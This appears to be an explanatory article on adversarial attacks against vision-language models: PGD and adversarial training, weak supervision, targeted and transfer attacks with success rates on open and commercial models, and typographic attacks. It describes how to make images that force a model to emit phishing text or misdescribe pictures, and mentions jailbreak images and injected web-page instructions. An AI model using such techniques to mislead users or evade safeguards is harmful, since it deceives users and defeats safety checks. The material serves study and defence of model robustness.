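# Adversarial robustness of vision-language models and the effect of weak supervision

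## What are vision-language models, adversarial examples and weak supervision?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. People can use one to search a photo collection with a written query, sort pictures into categories, or get a written answer to a question about a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or unwanted output, often through a change too small for a person to notice. Weak supervision is training on data whose labels are easy to collect but imprecise, such as the captions beside pictures on web pages, and most vision-language models are trained this way. Research on adversarial robustness measures how often a model still answers correctly when an adversary has chosen the input. The effect of weak supervision on this robustness is easily confused with its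 effect on ordinary accuracy, but they are separate questions.

### CLIP-type models and large vision-language models

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern vision-language model into three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that passes information between them. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers). The image encoder starts from an array of pixel values (height × width × three colour channels). In a common design, it cuts the array into square patches of, say, 16 × 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

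CLIP-type models are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and does not generate text. Both encoders output vectors with the same number of dimensions, and the model compares an image with a text using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

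Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. Comparing each image in the batch with each text gives N × N cosines, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatched ones. The contrastive loss is low when the true pairs have high cosines and the mismatched pairs low ones. With u for an image vector and v for a text vector, its image half is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

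The fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of image i among the N captions in the batch. The text half of the loss uses the probability of each caption's true image among the N images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature τ, which the model learns along with its weights, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences between cosines.

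Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption. They found this hard to scale because very different texts can accompany the same picture, so they switched to the easier task of picking out which text belongs to which image. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the loss treats about a billion pairings per batch as wrong. Some of those pairings are good matches. If a batch contains two photos of beagles, each photo's caption may also fit the other photo, but the loss still pushes that caption and photo apart.

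The trained model can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For example, to identify a dog's breed from a photo, the text encoder turns sentences such as "a photo of a beagle" and "a photo of a basset hound" into vectors. The model predicts the breed whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the photo's vector. Putting the class name in a sentence helps because training captions are rarely single words. A more detailed sentence, such as "a boxer, a type of pet", also shows which sense of an ambiguous name is meant.

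A small change in the cosines can reverse a confident prediction. Say the photo has a cosine of 0.30 with "beagle" and 0.25 with "basset hound". Radford and colleagues capped the scaling of the cosines at a factor of 100. At that cap, the two scores become 30 and 25, and the model's probability for "beagle" is e⁵, or about 148, times its probability for "basset hound". An attacker can reverse the answer by lowering the "beagle" cosine by 0.03 and raising the "basset hound" cosine by the same amount.

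A large vision-language model (LVLM) answers in free text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built the standard open example, LLaVA, from two existing models, CLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna. A projection layer, originally a single matrix W, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image as a sequence of extra "words" alongside the user's question. According to *StableLLaVA* (2023), the later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224.

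Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, only W changed, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, W and the language model both changed, on 158,000 samples of questions, answers and descriptions. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so every picture that reaches LLaVA's language model passes through weights that CLIP's web captions shaped. The training loss in both stages is the usual one for language models. For an image x, a prompt p and a correct answer made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

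$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, p)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Each term is small when the model gives high probability to the next correct token. Because the whole path from pixels to words is differentiable, anyone who holds the weights can compute how this loss responds to a change in any single pixel.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

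Let x be an image with correct label y, and let L(θ, x, y) be the model's loss on it. The attacker adds a change δ, an array of the same shape as the image, and looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value in δ, so the constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually receive it rescaled to between 0 and 1, so budgets are written as fractions such as 4/255. With that budget, a stored value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. Other limits are possible, such as one on the total squared change, but the per-pixel limit is the most common.

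The attacker raises the loss to make the model give a wrong output. Against a CLIP-type model, the altered image x + δ is a successful adversarial example when a wrong class has the highest cosine similarity to it. Attacks on an LVLM can be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss of the correct answer and accepts whatever the model produces instead. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a sentence and lowers its loss until the model produces it.

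The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A claim that a model is robust means little unless the threat model is specified. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. Otherwise it is black-box, and the attacker has to work from the model's outputs or a substitute model.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple classifier to show why changes as small as 4/255 can matter. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up, and the score changes by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight.

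An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 inputs. Let the average weight size be 0.001 and the budget 4/255. Changing one typical input moves the score by about 0.000016, which is nothing. Changing all of them moves it by

(4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4.

If the score was 1.5 and anything above zero means "beagle", the attacker can lower it to about −0.9, which changes the classifier's answer. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size exactly 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, the typical change in the score is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller. The attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up.

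The worked example uses a linear score, and researchers dispute how much of it carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) objects that networks are markedly non-linear along the directions these attacks take. Even for linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents high dimension only as a potential cause, and much depends on how the weights line up with the true distinction between the classes. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) surveys the explanations, including a rival account in which models learn features that predict the label well in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can spoil. Whichever explanation is right,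 the worked example shows that small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The best attack on a linear score is a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same step to networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and adds ε times those signs to the image. But a network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

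Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back inside the budget. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer: it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

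For example, a pixel value might be stored as 120, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The attack begins at a random point within the budget, say 122. The attacker holds the model's weights fixed and computes the loss and its gradient for the whole altered image. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so a brighter pixel would raise the loss, and the attacker increases the value to 123. The attacker recomputes the gradient before each further step, moving to 124 and then to 125. Because 125 is five away from the original and the budget allows only four, the projection clips the value back to 124. If the gradient later turns negative, the value starts to decrease. The attacker updates all 150,528 values in the image at once, for ten steps or a hundred, and the final image is the candidate adversarial example. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points.

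PGD can prove that an adversarial example exists, but when it finds none, a better search still might. Researchers therefore also test models with stronger attacks. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares defences for CLIP using ten-step PGD, a fairly light search, with a budget of 1/255.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

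$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximization finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, the trainer freezes the weights, runs PGD on every image, and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Each update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the trainer runs the attack again for the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about ten extra forward and backward passes, which is the main reason the method takes so much compute.

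If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed on that data. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a trained model is only known to resist the attacks that people have tried. The formula also gives no guarantee about changes outside the budget. Malik and colleagues use the same min-max form for LVLMs, with the token-by-token loss in place of a classification loss. Most work on CLIP-type models uses adversarial fine-tuning, which takes an already trained model and trains it briefly on attacked images. Versions of this method differ mainly in what they use for L.

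### Kinds of weak supervision

The label y appears in both halves of the min-max problem. The attack looks for changes that make the model less likely to answer y, and training pushes the model to answer y across the whole box of images within ε of the original. If the beagle photo is labeled "teapot", the attack makes the image look less like a teapot to the model, and the model is trained to answer "teapot" for every image in the box. Label quality could therefore matter to robustness in a way that it does not matter to ordinary accuracy. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on the type of error.

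Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides weak supervision into three types. In incomplete supervision, only some of the training examples have labels. In inexact supervision, the labels are too coarse, as when a label names an object in a picture without marking where it is. In inaccurate supervision, some labels are wrong. Real datasets mix the three types, so it is more useful to group weak supervision by where the labels come from. The beagle photo can be used as an example for each source.

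| Source of the signal | What the beagle photo might come with |
|---|---|
| Web caption | "Sunday at grandma's" |
| Randomly flipped label | "teapot" |
| Systematic labelling error | "basset hound", as on many other beagle photos in the set |
| Pseudo-label | "beagle", because a model trained on a small labelled set gave that class the highest probability |
| A weaker model's label | "basset hound", from a small image classifier, as a training target for a larger model |
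| Model-written caption | "A brown and white dog lies on a sofa beside a red cushion" (there is no cushion) |

CLIP learns from web captions. Radford and colleagues describe an older collection of 100 million photos in which many titles are automatic file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG and many descriptions are camera settings. For CLIP, they searched for pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 query terms. This excludes bare file names but does not guarantee that the text describes the picture, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls the resulting 400 million pairs noisy. Radford and colleagues note that earlier researchers described much the same approach as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, and they prefer "natural language supervision". An imprecise caption can still carry more information than a class label, since it may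 mention the sofa, the colour of the dog and what the dog is doing.

Label noise means wrong class labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes its forms with a table that gives, for each true class, the probability that the recorded label is each of the other classes. Under random (symmetric) noise, a share r of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, so with c classes each wrong class has probability r/(c − 1). Under systematic (asymmetric) noise, some errors are more likely than others. For example, a dog is mislabeled as a cat more often than as a fish.

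With 100 classes and 60 per cent random noise, 40 per cent of beagle photos are still labelled "beagle" and each wrong label appears on less than one per cent, so the correct label is by far the most common. If that 60 per cent are all labelled "basset hound" instead, the most common label is wrong, and collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this. Researchers often add random noise artificially because it is easy to produce and control. Human mistakes tend to depend on the picture as well as the class (a beagle half hidden behind a curtain is easier to mislabel), and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats such image-dependent noise as the more realistic model of annotation errors.

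Labels can also be wrong because an adversary has deliberately corrupted the training data, as in the label-flipping attacks that Song and colleagues mention. Adversarial examples are a different threat, because they alter the input to a trained model and leave the training data unchanged.

The remaining sources in the table are all models. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled example, usually to supplement a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. Pseudo-labels address what Zhou calls incomplete supervision, but some of them are inaccurate, so *Regularizing Neural Network Training via Identity-wise Discriminative Feature Suppression* (2022) counts them among the sources of noisy labels, along with paid crowdsourcing. Their errors reflect the labelling model's own mistakes, so they are seldom random.

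In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model labels the data that a more capable model learns from. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker vision model to label images and then adapts CLIP to those labels. This reverses the usual arrangement, knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform its teacher, but it may copy the teacher's mistakes.

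Model-written captions replace or supplement captions from the web. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) uses the vision-language model InternVL to write descriptions of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for adversarial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write the questions and answers for LLaVA's second training stage. The version they used accepted only text, so it worked from human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates. The resulting supervision is fluent and detailed, but GPT-4 could not check it against the images.

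### Three senses of doing well

Researchers use "robust" for two different properties, and people outside the field often confuse either one with accuracy. The beagle photo is an example of how the three differ.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The beagle photo is unaltered and comes from the same kind of source as the rest of the test set. Its cosine similarity is 0.30 with "a photo of a beagle" and 0.25 with "a photo of a basset hound", so the model classifies it correctly and it counts toward clean accuracy.

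Now suppose someone draws the same beagle in pencil. Almost every pixel differs from the photo by far more than 4/255 and the colour is gone, but a person still recognises the dog at once. If the cosines for the drawing are 0.26 and 0.22, the model is right again. Distribution-shift robustness is accuracy on images like this, which may be difficult but which no one made to fool the model. DomainNet, the dataset that Li and colleagues use, can measure it because it has the same 345 categories in six visual styles.

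To test adversarial robustness, an attacker starts from the original photo and runs PGD against the model with a budget of 4/255. The result looks the same to a person, but its cosine similarity is 0.21 with "beagle" and 0.29 with "basset hound", so the model misclassifies it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. On a given test set, it cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker may leave an image unchanged, because any image the model already misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker. No such rule links distribution-shift robustness to clean accuracy or robust accuracy. A model can handle drawings, paintings and bad lighting well and still fail on nearly every attacked photo, because those natural variations don't follow the model's gradient.

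The papers use "robustness" in different senses. Radford and colleagues call zero-shot CLIP more robust than comparable models trained on ImageNet, meaning more robust to distribution shift. Waseda and colleagues use "zero-shot robustness" to mean accuracy under attack on datasets that were not used in fine-tuning.

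## How do tiny changes to an image mislead these models?

An attacker can mislead a CLIP-type model by optimising the image to change its cosine similarities with the candidate texts. For a large vision-language model (LVLM), the attacker can optimise the image to change the output text, or to corrupt the image encoder's output without considering any text. An image made in any of these ways may also mislead a closed model whose weights the attacker can't see.

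### CLIP-type classification

Let u(x) be the vector of image x and v_y the vector of the sentence for its correct class, such as "a photo of a beagle". A simple untargeted objective pushes the two apart:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(u(x+\delta),\,v_y\big)$$

Malik and colleagues use this objective to test image encoders at a budget of 1/255. But lowering the cosine for the correct class doesn't always change the answer. If the cosine for "beagle" falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the one for "basset hound" falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the model still classifies the photo as a beagle. An attacker who knows the list of classes can instead raise the classification loss, which depends on how the correct class's cosine compares with the others.

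In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a text c and maximises cos(u(x + δ), v_c). Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They paired 50,000 ImageNet photos with random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos, then altered each photo to match its caption, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. On one CLIP model, the unaltered photos had a similarity of 0.142 with their unrelated captions. Pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from those captions scored 0.313. The attacked photos scored 0.570, and each took about 0.6 seconds to make.

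CLIP therefore scores the altered photo, which shows something else, as a far better match for the caption than a picture generated from the caption. A photo search that ranks by cosine similarity would put the altered photo near the top. Part of the reason is probably the contrastive loss, which only requires a true pair to score higher than the other pairs in its batch. Real photos can meet this requirement with cosines around 0.3, which leaves a wide range of higher scores that an optimised image can reach.

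### Captions and answers from LVLMs

Against an LVLM's output, the attacker works with the token-by-token loss L. With y as the correct caption or answer to prompt p, and y* as a text of the attacker's choosing, the untargeted and targeted objectives are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y^{*})$$

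Researchers were attacking captioning networks before LVLMs existed. According to Zhao and colleagues, most of that work studied older network designs and assumed white-box access or an untargeted goal. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein published an early systematic study of LVLMs, with untargeted and targeted attacks on models such as OpenFlamingo. Malik and colleagues follow their procedure for LLaVA.

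The captioning results use a score called CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same photo. It counts the words and short phrases they share and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so "beagle" counts for more than "a photo of". Researchers usually report the score multiplied by 100, but it is not a percentage and can exceed 100.

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder on 500 random images from each of six datasets. On unaltered COCO photos, its captions had a CIDEr score of 121.3. A single white-box attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range lowered the score to 12.9, and a limit of 8/255 lowered it to 6.3. Their strongest attack, which combines several runs and tries several correct captions, lowered the score at 8/255 to 1.6. A score that low means the captions shared almost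 no distinctive wording with the human ones, but it doesn't show whether they were fluent descriptions of the wrong scene or gibberish.

Average question-answering accuracy over four datasets also fell, from 54.55% to 12.5% under the single attack at 8/255 and to 0 under the strongest attack. One of the four, VQAv2, has many yes/no questions that a model could often get right by guessing, so a score of zero there means that the attack steers the model away from the correct answer rather than just hiding the picture from it.

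The single attack also missed some adversarial examples. On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in the photo, accuracy rose from 6.2% at a budget of 4/255 to 6.5% at 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

For the targeted attack, Malik and colleagues used 25 COCO photos and three target texts: "Please Reset Your Password", a line telling the user to visit a shortened web link, and an insult followed by a refusal to answer. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps on each combination of photo and text. Success rates against undefended LLaVA approached 100% at budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. With only 75 combinations at each budget, the true rates could be a few points lower, but the model is clearly highly vulnerable to this attack.

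An attacker with access to the model's weights can make it produce text like these targets, which don't describe a scene or follow from the content of any photo. A user might mistake that text for advice from the assistant. Jailbreak images use the same control over the output to make the model produce content it was trained to refuse.

### The image encoder alone

Everything the language model receives about a picture comes through the image encoder, so an attacker can work on the encoder and leave the rest of the model out of the calculation. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this approach on four open LVLMs. Let h(x) be the encoder's output for image x, and let x_t be a picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to describe. The targeted objective is

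$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x_t)\|^2$$

and the untargeted one pushes the output away from where it started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|^2$$

(The untargeted search has to begin from a very slightly noisy copy of the image. At the original image the distance is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow.)

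If the encoder gave exactly the same output for the altered beagle photo and a picture of a teapot, the language model would answer every question about the beagle photo as though it were the teapot picture. An attacker can therefore alter the photo without using the prompt or the language model. In practice the two outputs match only partly, and the language model may still detect traces of the dog.

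Attacking through the encoder takes much less computation than attacking through the full model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

Zini and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet photos and paired each with another random photo as its target. An attack might therefore have to make a model describe a photo of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Each model wrote a one-sentence description of the altered image. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, then judged whether that description matched the target's, for targeted attacks, or differed from the original's, for untargeted attacks. The attack budgets are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.05 and 0.20 are about 13/255 and 51/255.

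| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted success, 13/255 | Targeted success, 51/255 | Untargeted success, 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Untargeted attacks are much easier because almost any wrong description counts as a success. The untargeted figures may be somewhat too high, however, because some of the "successes" could be ordinary variation in how a model words its descriptions. The study reports no control in which the judge compares descriptions of unaltered or randomly noisy images. Even the smaller perturbation budget is more than one and a half times the 8/255 that Malik and colleagues used.

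The success rates for targeted attacks are more likely to be too low. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust because targeted attacks on it almost never worked. But quadrupling the attack budget didn't help at all, and the untargeted attack moved the same encoder's output far enough to change the description 93% of the time. The targeted search ran for only 50 steps, so it may have stopped before reaching its target.

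Zhao and colleagues had already matched an altered photo's features to those of a target image in 2023, but they used a substitute encoder rather than the victim's own. The newer study adds a direct measurement of how much an attacker can achieve with only the victim's encoder.

Two results from Malik and colleagues support the view that most of the damage happens in the encoder. They attacked LLaVA through the whole model, including the language model, and compared the visual features of attacked and clean versions of the same image. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.53, so the features were badly distorted before they reached the language model. They also built a version of LLaVA with two encoders, CLIP's and one trained to resist attacks. A single attack at 8/255 still cut its COCO score from 125.9 to 10.9, hardly better than the 8.4 with CLIP's encoder alone.

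### Transfer to closed models

Attacks on commercial models are usually black-box, because the companies keep the weights private. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the image on open models, called surrogates, and then submits it to the closed model, called the victim. The attack works if the victim's encoder responds to the same changes as the surrogates do.

Zhao and colleagues studied this in 2023, when the public could not yet use GPT-4's image input. They attacked six open models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. For each photo, they chose a target caption and used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar the model's response was to it. Responses to unaltered photos already scored between 0.39 and 0.46, so these scores are not success rates.

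Zhao and colleagues compared two objectives, matching the photo directly to the target caption and matching it to a picture generated from that caption. Caption matching gave higher similarity on the surrogate (0.570 against 0.302 on the CLIP model above) but transferred worse to other models. On MiniGPT-4, the response score rose from 0.417 to 0.443 with caption matching and to 0.522 with image matching. They suggest that the caption-matched image overfits, relying on peculiarities of one pair of encoders that other models don't share.

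Transfer alone barely affected LLaVA, raising its score from 0.388 to 0.400. The score rose to 0.542 when the researchers also queried LLaVA. They tried many small random changes to the image, observed which ones brought the response closer to the target, and used the results to estimate a gradient. This method needs no access to the model's weights, but each estimate took 100 queries.

All six models are now old, and LLaVA's apparent resistance did not last. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.5% targeted success against the later LLaVA-1.6. The paper used twice the budget and a different measure, so the results are not directly comparable, but attackers have become better at transfer.

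The same study has the most recent results for commercial models. Jia and colleagues optimised each image on five open models at once: three CLIP models, a vision-only encoder called DINOv2, and a small LVLM. Within a budget of 16/255, they moved the image's features towards those of a target photo, both overall and region by region. They tested each victim model on 1,000 pairs of source and target images, asking it to describe both the altered image and the target. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as success, which they take to mean that the descriptions share a main subject.

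They also ran earlier attacks with the same surrogates and budget. The best of these on average was MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026).

| Commercial model | MPCAttack | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
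| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August 2026) | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 71.3% | 81.2% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the table doesn't include their latest ones. The results give little reason to expect a new release to fix the problem. The GPT-5.6 models were harder to mislead than GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

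Jia and colleagues were testing their own method, so their results call for some caution. Chance agreement between descriptions is a minor concern, though. One of the older attacks they ran succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the first six models, so the judge rarely produces a false match.

The cut-off of 0.5 matters far more. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a cut-off of 0.9. Both studies ran an older method called M-Attack against GPT-5.4, and it succeeded 21.9% of the time at 0.5 but only 0.3% at 0.9. The average similarity was nearly the same in both studies (0.255 and 0.268), so the descriptions were probably about equally close to the target, and the cut-off probably explains most of the gap.

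At the stricter cut-off, the new attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* had success rates of 3.8% on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The rates were similar for versions that reason before answering, at 3.3%, 15.0% and 4.6%. A transferred image can often make a commercial model name the wrong main subject, but it seldom produces a close match to the target's full description. Making the model name the wrong subject may still be enough to get a picture past a content filter.

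Other studies report similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, both since replaced. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, all three models described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These illustrations give no success rate, but they show that the attack can work through the interface ordinary users have.

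With these models too, untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. In one set of tests, MPCAttack succeeded 64.0% of the time when any wrong description counted as a success and 29.5% of the time when the description had to match a target.

### What helps transfer and what limits it

Many LVLMs use CLIP's image encoder or a close relative, and an image that distorts the output of one copy of an encoder will distort the output of every other copy in the same way. Attacking several different encoders together helps to mislead models whose encoder is unknown, because a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

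To test the role of the encoder, Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different image encoders, made adversarial images on one version, and tried them on the others. Images made at 8/255 on a version with a large adversarially trained encoder cut that version's COCO score from 110.4 to 46.6. On the standard CLIP version, which has no defence, the same images lowered the score only from 126.5 to 113.8, even though both versions share a language model.

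Results for the Qwen2.5-VL family fit this pattern. Zini and colleagues note that its 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter models share the same vision encoder. Attacks by Jia and colleagues succeeded 82.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model and 82.3% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter model, so a language model roughly ten times the size made almost no difference.

Images altered to mislead one encoder do not always mislead a related one, and transfer can run in one direction only. Malik and colleagues describe transfer among CLIP-based encoders as high. Yet images made on standard CLIP only lowered the score of a LLaVA with FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned copy of CLIP's encoder, from 117.9 to 114.1. Images made on FARE lowered the standard LLaVA's score from 126.5 to 44.9. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning removed many of the original encoder's weaknesses,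 while the changes needed to mislead FARE also mislead the original.

Researchers can only infer that shared encoders play a role in attacks on commercial models, because the companies don't publish their encoders and outsiders can't check whether they share a design or training data with CLIP. Images made to mislead open models can also mislead commercial ones, which suggests that their encoders respond to many of the same features, whatever the reason.

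Attacks tend to transfer less well when the surrogate is older or less similar to the target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used ALBEF, an earlier vision-language model, as the surrogate for attacks that altered both the image and the text, then asked the target models whether the two matched. Three existing attacks misled an open LLaVA model about 90% of the time but Qwen2.5-VL models only 50% to 67%. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models resisted better than its smaller GPT-4.1 models.

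These attacks are also limited by their budget, the maximum change allowed to the image. The high success rates on commercial models come from changes of up to 16/255, twice what Malik and colleagues needed to reduce LLaVA's answers to zero with full access to the model. Zhao and colleagues tried budgets from 2/255 to 64/255 on one open model and found that larger changes damaged the picture's quality while their effect on the response levelled off.

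Simple image processing also removes some of the effect. On a sample of 100 image pairs, the attack of Jia and colleagues succeeded 85.5% of the time on average against the first six commercial models in the table. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences they tried, a trained network that cleans the image, reduced it to 58.7%. An attacker who knew which filter was in use might do better. The sample seems easier to attack than the full set of 1,000 pairs, where the same attack averaged 75.0% against these models, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

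Nearly all of these experiments feed the altered file directly into the model. A robot or car gets its images from a camera, and changes in distance, angle and lighting alter every pixel. Zhao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. Attacks may still succeed under these conditions. Zini and colleagues cite a 2024 study of vision-language models for driving in which physical attacks, optimised through the full model, pushed vehicles off their intended path in 70% of trials.

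## How do visible text, altered prompts and jailbreak images mislead them?

The attacks described so far rely on pixel changes that people rarely notice. Attackers can also write a word on an object, misspell a search query, optimise an image to undo a chatbot's safety training, or leave instructions on a web page for an agent to find. These attacks need different kinds of access to the model and exploit different gaps in its training.

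### Words written in a picture

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts a visible, misleading word in the picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put false handwritten labels on everyday objects such as an apple and found that CLIP often changed its classification. The attacker needs a pen and a rough idea of what the model recognises, but doesn't need to query the model or have its weights or gradients.

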